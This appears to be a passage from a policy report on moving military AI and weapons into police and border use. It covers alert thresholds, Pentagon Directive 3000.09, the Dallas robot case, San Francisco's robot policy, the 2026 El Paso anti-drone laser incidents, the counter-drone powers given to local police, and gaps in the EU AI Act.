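The right *threshold* depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose *p* is the probability that a threat is real, *F* is the cost of acting on a false alert and *M* is the cost of ignoring a real one. Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

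*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the builders assumed that a missed attack was nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 0.1. If a police department thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold should be 0.9. A score of 0.6 would therefore trigger an alert at a military outpost but not in the department's town. This calculation suits alerts that prompt someone to take a closer look, but it can't justify a shooting, because no court would accept a judgment about which error is worse as a reason to think that a particular person was dangerous.

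*Target classes* are the categories the software can assign, such as "armed person" or "hostile vehicle". Someone carrying a rifle near a front line is probably a combatant, but in a county where many people hunt, they may be a hunter. The software may also assign the wrong category. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They add that repeatedly tuning a model for one place can make it worse in others, even those its training data covered.

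The *default response* is what the system does if the operator does nothing. Suppose a system sends 200 alerts a month and the operator fails to answer 5% of them in time. If the default is to fire, the system uses force ten times a month without anyone's approval; if it is to hold, the system takes no action on those ten alerts. A crew under rocket attack may sensibly choose to fire by default at incoming rockets. It's hard to think of a police use against people where firing by default would be lawful.

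Military operators often have little *time for review* because incoming weapons are fast. Police sometimes have only seconds too, and the Court in *Graham* allowed for officers' split-second judgements. A police operator watching a screen from a safe room has a weaker claim to that allowance, unless someone else is in immediate danger.

Even when a human makes the decision, the way a system presents its output can rush them. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. Their superiors had told them the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. None of the three was armed or carrying a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that the killings had violated the right to life. The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly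 believed what they had been told, but the authorities had presented guesses as near certainties to men trained to shoot until a suspect was dead. Software that displays a score of 0.7 as a red box marked "armed" could mislead a police marksman in the same way.

### The same alert at an outpost and on a ranch

One risk that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe is that an AI system on border patrol could mistake warning shots for an attack and recommend returning fire. Suppose a sensor post watching a fence at night correctly reports two shots and one person with a rifle, 300 metres away and walking towards the fence.

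At an outpost that gunmen have attacked twice that week, a soldier could reasonably treat the shots as a hostile act. The soldier still needs positive identification, since the man might be an allied soldier or a farmer scaring off a thief, and has to consider who is in the house behind the target. If he is satisfied on both points, he may fire without knowing who the man is or giving him a chance to surrender.

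On a Texas ranch, the man may be shooting at coyotes. Most adults in the state are allowed to carry a rifle openly, and firing one on their own land is usually legal. The alert is a good reason for a deputy to drive out and look, but it doesn't show that the man is threatening anyone. The deputy would need more facts before using force, such as that the man is aiming at a neighbour's house.

The police can change the label so that the screen shows "two shots, no other person seen nearby" instead of "hostile". They can also remove any suggested response beyond sending someone to check. A more accurate sensor wouldn't help, because the alert was already right.

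### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has a written process for catching this kind of mismatch in its own weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the revised text. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but doesn't have to approve each shot.

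Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who aren't targets, and that the weapon will stop or ask the operator if it can't finish within the intended time and area. At the second review, they also check that tests were realistic and training is adequate.

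For a police reviewer, the most useful part of the directive is the requirement for a new senior review when an approved weapon's mission, operating environment or targets change so much that they fall outside the original approval. If the Army moved a weapon from an Iraqi highway to an American suburb, the change would surely require a new review. But the directive applies only to bodies within the Department of Defense, so a sheriff who bought the same weapon would not have to get one.

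The directive has large gaps even for the military. It exempts from senior review weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases against incoming objects. An anti-drone laser like those used near the Texas border might avoid review under either exemption. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. And the directive doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon, which probably leaves out many programs that only recommend targets. Police are far more likely to buy such advisory software than an autonomous gun. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would likewise extend oversight to AI that advises on lethal force.

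Pentagon lawyers must review each new weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Many other countries have a similar duty under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A weapon can pass such a review and still be a poor choice for police. For example, an 1899 declaration bans the use in war of bullets that expand in the body, and armies generally avoid them. Police often prefer them, partly because an ordinary military bullet is more likely to pass through its target and hit someone behind.

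### The directive's status in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no public report of a new text had appeared by early December. The memorandum's broader AI policy also covers civilian agencies with a national security role, which may include parts of Homeland Security, but the order to update the directive applies only to the Pentagon.

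Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary, warning that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths and asking what staff the Pentagon had assigned to prevent such harm (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for a narrower change, because people routinely confuse weapons that fire only at targets an operator chose with weapons that an operator merely supervises. A police buyer should ask which of the two a supplier means by "human oversight".

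Congress may put the process into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added it to a draft defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require weapons to let operators intervene and to keep records of how they selected targets, and it would create a database of failures and near misses. But the office that would check the weapons' performance faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Existing law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

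Outsiders know little about how the directive has worked. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the policy. In October, Congress's auditors published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. Still, a police department shouldn't take the Army's use of a product as proof that it passed a review, and should ask to see the approval and any conditions attached.

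### The Dallas robot

In the best-known case of an American police force killing someone with a robot, the robot had no autonomy. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building and negotiated for about two hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. Police then put about a pound of C-4 explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot to the other side of a wall from him and detonated the explosive.

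The British Army built the first bomb-disposal robot, Wheelbarrow, in 1972 to keep its soldiers away from bombs in Northern Ireland. According to P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009), some American soldiers in Iraq armed small scouting robots by strapping mines to them. It is unclear whether anyone in Dallas knew about this. The police chief, David Brown, said his officers had improvised their plan in 15 to 20 minutes.

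None of the controls described so far would have stopped the officers. The city had bought the robot in 2008 for about $151,000, so a ban on surplus weapons would have made no difference. Because an operator steered it and chose the target, even the Army wouldn't have needed a senior review under Directive 3000.09. The only legal test was the ordinary one for deadly force, and in 2018 a grand jury declined to charge them.

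Brown said "we saw no other option but to use our bomb robot", because any other approach would have exposed officers to grave danger. His defence is strong on the facts, since Johnson had killed five people, was still armed and was threatening to kill more. If a police sniper could lawfully have shot him, it's hard to see why killing him with a robot would have been unlawful.

A robot also removes some of the danger that justifies killing. An officer facing a gunman in a corridor may have to shoot before the gunman does. If police can keep everyone out of range and send in a machine, they can often wait, or use it to deliver a phone or tear gas. Johnson's claim about bombs made waiting riskier in Dallas, but police will usually have more time than they did there. A bomb is also harder to aim than a rifle. In 1985, Philadelphia police dropped one from a helicopter onto the house of a radical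 group called MOVE. The fire killed 11 people, including five children, and destroyed about 60 homes.

Velez weighs police groups' broader case for military equipment against the research. The National Association of Police Organizations calls the equipment "lifesaving", and one study found fewer assaults on officers who had protective clothing and armour. Other studies linked equipment to lower crime, but the effect disappeared when researchers repeated the analysis with data for each police agency instead of each county. Another study found that vehicles made no difference to officer casualties and that departments receiving more equipment killed more civilians. These studies cover military equipment in general, and armed robots are too rare for anyone to have measured their effect.

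### San Francisco's reversal

San Francisco tried to set a rule on police robots' use of force before it needed one. A 2021 California law requires police to get elected officials' approval for a policy on their military equipment, including robots. When the city's police submitted their policy in 2022, Aaron Peskin, a member of the Board of Supervisors, added a sentence forbidding robots to use force against anyone. The police replaced it with a clause allowing robots to use deadly force when the risk to the lives of the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other option.

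On 29 November the board approved the policy by eight votes to three, after amending it so that only a few senior commanders could authorise such use, and only after considering alternatives. The department had 17 robots, 12 of them working. It said it had no plans to fit them with guns but might use them to deliver explosives against a violent suspect in an extreme case, much as the Dallas police had.

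Protests followed, and a week later the board reversed itself, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Supporters could fairly say that the city had given up a tool it would hardly ever use but might badly need in a mass shooting. But the clause was flawed because police could partly create the condition that allowed them to use the robot. A gunman alone in a sealed room is an imminent risk to officers mainly if their commanders send them in. A better clause would require an imminent threat to someone police can't move out of danger, and would specify who must check for bystanders before an explosion.

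### State laws on armed drones and robots

State legislatures have paid more attention to armed drones than to armed ground robots. Virginia bars public bodies from deploying weaponised drones, with an exception for certain coastal facilities. Minnesota banned weapons on police drones in 2020, and Illinois did so in 2023. North Dakota's 2015 law bans only lethal weapons. Its sponsor had wanted to ban all weapons, but an amendment backed by a police association allowed Tasers and tear gas. Since 2018, federal law has also barred anyone from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration.

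These laws apply to aircraft, so they wouldn't cover a robot on wheels or tracks like the one in Dallas. California's equipment law covers ground robots. It requires a public policy and a vote, but leaves the choice about lethal force to local officials. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have banned weapons on robots of any kind, with some exceptions. In a state that regulates only drones, a police chief who wanted to repeat what Dallas did would face the general law on deadly force and any rules in the department's manual. Legislatures amend drone laws often, so a reviewer should check the current text.

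## Testing a weapon for civilian airspace: anti-drone lasers on the Texas border

In 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) borrowed an Army laser to shoot down drones on the Texas border. State laws on armed drones protect people on the ground from weapons in the air, but here the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, was worried about people in planes behind the laser's targets. The FAA and the Pentagon finished assessing that risk only after two firings had gone wrong.

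### Which parts of the laser are automatic

LOCUST is a 20-kilowatt laser that AeroVironment makes for destroying small drones. The Army calls its vehicle-mounted version the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, or AMP-HEL. Trevithick (2026), in *This Is The LOCUST Laser That Reportedly Prompted Closing El Paso’s Airspace*, explains how the laser works. Radars and radio-signal detectors alert the crew to a possible drone, and the laser's video and infrared cameras then find and track the object. Once the operator fires, the beam has to stay on the drone until it burns a hole, so the laser can fire at only one target at a time. Lasers of this kind generally have a range of a few miles.

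Pressing the fire button also starts a series of automatic checks. According to an AeroVironment executive quoted by the defence news site C4ISRNet, these include checks that the laser is pointing away from protected zones, that it has locked onto a target, and that its subsystems and safety switches are in order. If any check fails, the laser doesn't fire. None of the checks the executive listed identifies the target, so a laser locked onto a party balloon or a friendly drone could pass them all. The crew has to judge what the target is.

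Commanders in a combat zone usually control the airspace and can keep civilian aircraft out, but over a city an airliner may be behind the target. Altman (2026), in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example*, recalls that in October 2024 a test official at Northern Command, which runs military operations in North America, said his main worry was "the impact of the laser when it moves beyond its target". He wondered about aircraft, satellites and hikers on a hill. The command was not yet considering lasers for use at home.

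Hitting the drone can also be dangerous, because shiny materials scatter the beam. Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work* notes that US pilots reported 12,840 laser strikes in 2024, mostly from handheld pointers. LOCUST's 20-kilowatt beam is four million times as powerful as an ordinary legal pointer, which emits at most 5 milliwatts. That ratio overstates the difference in danger, because harm also depends on distance and beam spread, but it explains why the regulator wanted data.

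LOCUST's war record couldn't have supplied the data. The Army has confirmed that it deployed two LOCUST units abroad, but Scientific American reports that soldiers' feedback on laser prototypes was "not overwhelmingly positive". The magazine's expert, the engineer Iain Boyd, doubted that US forces had ever fired such a laser operationally before El Paso. According to C4ISRNet, France used lasers to protect the 2024 Paris Olympics, but those had a tenth of LOCUST's power. Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, and nobody had established one for LOCUST that included passenger jets.

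### February 2026, day by day

At the start of February the FAA was still assessing the risk to other aircraft. Altman cites a New York Times report that FAA officials had warned the Pentagon they would have to close the airspace unless they got enough time and information. The FAA and the Pentagon planned to meet on 20 February, according to The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff*.

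Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless agreed to let CBP use the laser, according to an official cited in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). CBP was probably involved because its legal powers differ from the military's. Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the military stop drones that threaten its own bases and missions, but doesn't give it general authority to police the airspace. Section 124n of Title 6 gives CBP separate, limited powers to protect certain sites.

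Before 10 February, somebody fired the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso's airport. Most reports date the firing to the same week as the closure, though Altman puts it a week earlier.

At 11.30 p.m. on Tuesday 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace within ten miles of El Paso, citing only "special security reasons". The closure was meant to last ten days, and the security association ASIS International points out that it would have ended the day after the planned meeting. The FAA may have wanted to keep planes away until it had answers, but no official has confirmed this.

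The FAA lifted the ban on Wednesday 11 February, after nearly eight hours. The Texas Tribune reports that airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures. Medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. Neither the mayor nor the district's member of Congress had any warning. Text messages in NOTUS's *‘Mass Confusion’* show local officials trying to work out what was happening.

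On Wednesday 25 February, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso, used a LOCUST laser to shoot down a small CBP drone. Altman and Newdick report in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026) that the FAA then widened an existing flight restriction there until 24 June. Commercial flights weren't affected.

Accounts conflict over who fired the earlier shot. An official told NPR that CBP had fired and that the target now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). A source also told Axios that CBP had fired (*Laser weapon that shut down El Paso's skies was LOCUST system*, 2026), but a US official told Fox News that the military had. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem described the episode as a "joint agency task force mission", which didn't settle the question (Associated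 Press, *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission*, 2026).

Reports disagree even more about the target. Trevithick writes that CBS News' sources described one balloon, but one official said the military's equipment had also disabled at least one cartel drone that week. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot near Fort Bliss hit nothing. The administration said that cartel drones had entered US airspace and the Pentagon had disabled them, but it gave ABC News no evidence. Border residents objected that cartel drones come over nearly every day without an airport closing. The balloon account is the best supported, although the officials behind it are anonymous.

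Nobody disputes that in the Fort Hancock incident the sensors correctly detected a drone and the crew thought it looked threatening. A phone call would have prevented the shot, because CBP had launched the drone without telling the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

The agencies also disagreed about what the law required. On 26 February Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that 14 months of coordination had preceded the El Paso incident and that the Pentagon didn't need the FAA's approval. Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s Failures* (2026) says section 130i requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before the military uses its powers. Both claims about the law can be true,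 since a duty to assess risk together doesn't give the FAA a veto. But the FAA said the Pentagon had never supplied the data for an assessment, and its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers the El Paso operation "was not well coordinated". Duckworth, a Democrat, asked three inspectors general to investigate. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, also said coordination had fallen far short.

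### What the March tests measured

On 7 and 8 March, evaluators from several agencies, including the FAA, tested the AMP-HEL laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to find out what its beam would do to an airliner and whether the system would prevent it from firing when an aircraft was in the way.

For the damage test, testers fired at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds from the laser's maximum effective range. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, said this caused no structural damage. Eight seconds on one spot is a demanding test, because a plane flying at 150 miles an hour covers a third of a mile in that time, and a stray beam would sweep across it in much less than eight seconds.

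The test distance was less demanding, because the airport at El Paso is beside the base and planes there could be much closer than the maximum range. If a beam's width grows in proportion to distance, a plane at half the range receives about four times the intensity, and one at a quarter of the range about 16 times. The task force's deputy director, Colonel Scott McLellan, said that testers fired from various distances, but officials have described a result only for the longest one. That result concerns the aircraft's structure. The FAA had also worried about pilots' eyes, and officials haven't described any measurement of that risk.

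For the other test, crews flew several aircraft behind simulated targets. The laser detected the aircraft's signals and wouldn't fire. The most convincing result came by accident, when the laser shut itself off and puzzled the testers until they found that it had picked up a plane approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away.

Officials haven't published how many times they tried this. If a safety device works in all of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. With 30 perfect trials, the rate could still be about 10%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000. A reviewer should ask for the number of trials, and also about aircraft that transmit nothing, as some gliders and older light planes legally do in much of rural America. McLellan said the tests included "unknown aircraft", which may cover them.

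AeroVironment later worded its finding carefully, reporting no adverse impact on civilian aircraft "during controlled evaluation scenarios", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run* (2026). The tests weren't designed to catch the mistakes made in February. The same type of laser had shot down CBP's drone ten days before the tests began, and a better shut-off for airliners would probably not have prevented that.

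### The agreement of 10 April

On 10 April the two agencies announced that they had completed the safety assessment and signed an agreement. The announcement contains two different conclusions (FAA, 2026). It states that the lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft", which allows for some added risk, but Bedford says that they "do not present an increased risk to the flying public", which rules out any added risk.

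The announcement's only condition is that the Pentagon continue to coordinate with the FAA so that the laser doesn't affect civilian aircraft, pilots, navigation equipment or air traffic services. JIATF-401 declined to give DefenseScoop the agreement, and the FAA didn't immediately respond to a request for it. A spokesperson for the task force said its framework would apply "from the start" to any counter-drone system in the United States.

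C4ISRNet criticizes the agreement because it doesn't appear to settle who has the final say over a shot where the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority. That uncertainty contributed to both closures in February. Without the text, outsiders also can't tell whether the agreement requires CBP to report its own drone flights to the soldiers, the step that failed at Fort Hancock.

### Results since August

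The military next announced laser shoot-downs in late August, after soldiers of Joint Task Force-Southern Border disabled three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on the 25th and 26th. DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down* (2026) reports that the soldiers were working under Northern Command in support of CBP, so this time the Army was operating its own weapon. Military officials told CBS News in September that they now coordinate regularly with the FAA.

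The military called the three drones hostile because they supported activities that posed "a physical threat" to troops and border agents. Mexico's Defense Ministry described them as commercial-style drones that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). Both descriptions may be true. Cartels have dropped explosives from drones in Mexico, but there was no known case of an armed cartel drone inside the United States. The military hasn't named the operators of the three drones, so outsiders can't check whether it identified them correctly.

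By early September the laser had destroyed 11 drones in ten days, and officials said that drone activity in the valley had fallen by roughly 75%. The same officials conceded that smugglers might have changed their routes (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). If flights moved 50 miles up the river, drone activity would fall sharply in the valley but not along the border as a whole.

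The percentage is also hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a fall from 400 drones a day to 100 and a fall from eight to two are both 75%. Existing counts vary widely depending on how an incident is defined. Homeland Security detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024, or about 148 a day, while military officials have cited more than 1,000 incursions a month. The comparison covers less than two weeks of laser use, and the weather or a pause in smuggling could also have reduced drone traffic.

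The laser may still deter smugglers. Jamming, which the military already used, sends some drones back to their owners, who can fly them again. A burnt drone has to be replaced, and 11 losses in ten days might persuade a smuggler to stay away for a while. Weekly drone counts over several months, in the valley and in the sectors on either side of it, would show whether the laser had that effect. To judge whether it was safe, a reviewer instead needs the number of shots, how often the shut-off activated, and what each target turned out to be.

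### Counter-drone powers for local police

While the agencies were sorting out the border laser, the government was preparing to let thousands of other officers stop drones. Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies had that power. That month, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence bill, extending the power to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. They may act against drones that pose a credible threat to people, major events, critical infrastructure or prisons.

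The Justice and Homeland Security departments put the act into effect with an interim final rule on 1 July 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring sets out the rule's conditions in *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Subject | What an agency must do |
|---|---|
| Training | Pass an online FBI course to detect and track drones or warn their operators; train in person at the FBI's centre to disable or seize them |
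| Equipment | Use approved types of technology, and only approved products once the government has listed any of that type |
| Radio | Get permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for anything that transmits |
| Planning | For operations that may disable or seize drones, notify the FBI 30 days ahead and submit a plan, with a lawyer's certification, 7 days ahead |
| Airspace | Coordinate with the FAA before starting; tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a system that disables drones, or as soon as practical, and again at the end |
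| Reporting | File a report within 48 hours of disabling or confiscating a drone, or of the end of an operation |
| Privacy | Collect as little data as possible; delete intercepted communications within 180 days, with exceptions; keep a searchable audit trail for six years |

An officer with only the online certificate may not disable a drone, even in an emergency. An agency or officer that knowingly skips the required notices or reports can be fined up to $100,000 per violation or lose the authority to counter drones. A first procedural lapse carries no penalty if the agency reports it and has tried in good faith to comply.

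Coordination with the FAA is the most important condition for safety. Five minutes is too long for the call to air traffic control to protect a plane that is already nearby. At 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, the plane would cover about 24 miles in that time. Coordination before an operation was also missing in El Paso. On paper, a sheriff's team now has clearer public rules on airspace than the soldiers with the laser do.

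Equipment approval is weaker at first. Until the government lists specific products of a given type, a trained officer may use any product of that type after taking the manufacturer's course. Police may therefore start using a system before the FAA and other agencies have done the reviews that lead to a listing. The FCC's rules partly close this gap for jammers, because its blanket temporary permission to transmit covers only systems on the approved list, according to the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*.

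One weakness of the privacy limits is that agencies may keep intercepted communications beyond 180 days for an ongoing investigation or lawsuit. A similar exception in Baltimore let the company keep most of its aerial images. The drone rule at least requires a documented reason for keeping communications longer and a review every 90 days of data kept under a security exception, both of which an auditor could check.

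The departments put the rule into force without the usual step of first publishing a proposal for comment, and accepted comments afterwards, until 4 September. They cited the act's 180-day deadline and urgent public safety needs. The deadline is a poor excuse, because they had known about it since December. The safety argument is better, since the men's football World Cup was already under way in 11 American cities and the country was about to celebrate its 250th anniversary.

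*Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026), by another law firm, Morgan Lewis, argues that federal teams couldn't have covered so many events at once, and calls the new framework one of the most structured yet for stopping drones. The rule also allows standing plans for venues with regular events, so a stadium's police don't have to start over before every match. Giving 30 days' notice is much harder for a protest or a manhunt.

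Morgan Lewis reports that US agencies seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites. Its figure includes ten unauthorised aircraft that F-16 fighters intercepted during the final, though these were more likely light planes than drones. The total doesn't separate dangerous drones from those belonging to fans who wanted to photograph the stadium.

The new rule cannot account for most of these seizures either. It came into force almost three weeks into the tournament, and an agency that filed its 30-day notice on the first possible day would have had to wait until 31 July, 12 days after the final, unless the government waived the notice. Federal teams and the local officers they had deputised probably made most of the seizures. If departments publish their 48-hour reports, those would be better evidence of how local police use their new powers.

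## Finding which reviews no longer apply

A Pentagon nominee could point to 14 months of coordination before the border laser incident at El Paso, but nobody had finished the assessment that mattered to airline passengers. Comparing two written lists would have exposed the omission. Transfers easily create such gaps because military reviewers are no longer responsible for a system once it leaves the armed forces, and civil reviewers may not know it has arrived.

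### Two lists, and what is missing between them

An agency can find which reviews no longer apply by comparing two lists. The first lists every review the system has passed, with the reviewer, the date, and the use and conditions covered. The second lists every review that the new use requires, by law or agency policy. It's best to write the second list before reading the supplier's file, because people who read the file first tend to base the list on the reviews in it. A military review meets a requirement on the second list only if it covered the same question about the same use.

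Suppose a city's police want to buy video software that an army uses to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The comparison might look like this.

| Question | Who answered it for the army | Who must answer it for the police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use lawful? | Military lawyers, under the law of war, if the software counts as part of a weapon | Police lawyers, under search and privacy law | Gap |
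| How often is it wrong? | Army testers, on footage from a combat zone | Testers using the city's own cameras and alert threshold | Gap |
| Can it injure anyone? | Military safety engineers | A civil regulator, for example if the software steers a drone | Partly covered |
| Can outsiders break into it? | Military security staff | The police force's security staff | Partly covered |
| What happens to personal data? | Probably nobody | A privacy or data protection officer | Gap |
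| Can an officer explain the result in court? | Nobody | Prosecutors, then a judge and the defence | Gap |

A military safety review only partly covers police use because an army may accept a different level of risk. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882, engineers remove hazards where they can, reduce the others, and compare the remaining risk with set thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces such thresholds to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who described two scales for counting harm. On the individual scale, each further day of harm to the same person counts for more than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. The societal scale covers events that kill or injure many people at once. Starr thought armies and autocracies relied too heavily on the societal scale,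 while democracies used both.

Even when software never injures anybody, it matters whether its errors fall repeatedly on one person or are spread across many. A system that wrongly flags one commuter every day for a year can have the same average error rate as one that wrongly flags 365 people once each. Police need to know which of the two they are buying, and an army test that reports only the average doesn't show this.

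Whether a method will stand up in court is the easiest question to overlook, since soldiers and intelligence analysts rarely have to answer it. *Artificial Intelligence Application Approaches for Law Enforcement* (Bloedorn, Carlisle and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges and juries have to be able to trust police methods. An officer who testifies that "AI told us it was so" hasn't explained anything. The paper comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and favours police use of AI. It recommends starting with translation and paperwork and leaving more intrusive uses until the legal groundwork exists.

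Each gap then needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it. Otherwise, the police agency, the supplier and the army may each assume that another has dealt with it. The agency also needs to review the list of gaps again when the system's use changes. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to do this for autonomous weapons, but a police agency has to write its own rule.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

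The European Union's AI Act sets its most demanding requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include many systems used by police and border agencies, which Annex III lists by purpose. Providers must manage risks, document their data and show that the system complies before they sell it. Public bodies that use these systems also have duties.

None of this applies to a purely military system. Article 2(3) excludes from the Act any AI that is sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion depends on the system's use, whether the organisation behind it is an army or a private company.

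Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a military system used for law enforcement, even temporarily, comes within the Act, and whoever uses it that way should make sure it complies. If a provider sells one product for both military and police work, the Act covers it from the start and the provider has to ensure compliance, although military use remains exempt. Recitals explain a law and don't create duties on their own, but this one follows naturally from the word "exclusively" in the article.

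As written, then, the Act covers transfers to police, but critics say such transfers can escape it in practice. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports several versions of this complaint. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, says the Act doesn't explicitly address products with both military and civil uses, but Recital 24 does. The other complaints need closer examination.

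### Missing documents and missing notice

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that it is too late to check a military system when it reaches the civil market, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that systems built on classified or biased military data may fail EU standards. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that armies have their own procurement and certification rules, which are mandatory in practice.

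A purely military system will not have gone through the EU AI Act's conformity assessment, and a military certificate covers different requirements. But the Act makes no exception for police who lack the paperwork. If nobody can reconstruct where the training data came from, a police force can't show that a high-risk system complies and shouldn't use it. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and this could include a force that adapts an army's software. Few forces have the staff to carry out these duties. The risk is that a force will use a system with incomplete documentation and that no regulator will check.

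Whether a regulator examines a transferred system depends partly on whether anyone notifies it. The EU AI Act does not require an army or its supplier to announce a transfer, but it does require notice when a public body starts a high-risk use. Under *Article 27*, the body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong for them, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products. The body is exempt from this notice in urgent cases where the authority has allowed a system into use early for reasons such as public security.

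Public authorities must also register each high-risk use in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. A regulator can therefore learn of a transfer from the database, but journalists can't, nor can defence lawyers who want to know how police found a client.

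*Automating Authority*, by the civil liberties campaign group Statewatch, describes how police lobbied for such exceptions. An informal group of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, worked on the draft law. According to an internal document, it brought about "important changes" in EU governments' position, including on whether police had to publicly disclose the AI systems they use. Statewatch also objects that providers can assess their own systems and decide they aren't high-risk. A provider that does so must still register the system and keep a record of its reasoning for regulators, though a 2026 amendment reduced the information it has to register.

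These triggers apply only to purposes listed in Annex III, which include identifying people by their faces and assessing the risk that a particular person will offend. Software that ranks streets for burglary patrols, or follows unidentified cars from the air, may not be covered. Reviewers of such transfers therefore can't rely on the AI Act to ensure that a regulator is notified.

### When national security is the reason given

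A government could also keep a system outside the Act by calling its new use national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) examines how far that would work. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice described threats to national security as ones that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The court distinguished them from the general and permanent risk of serious crime or disorder, which falls under public security and stays within EU law. Ordinary policing is clearly a public security matter, and most border control probably is too.

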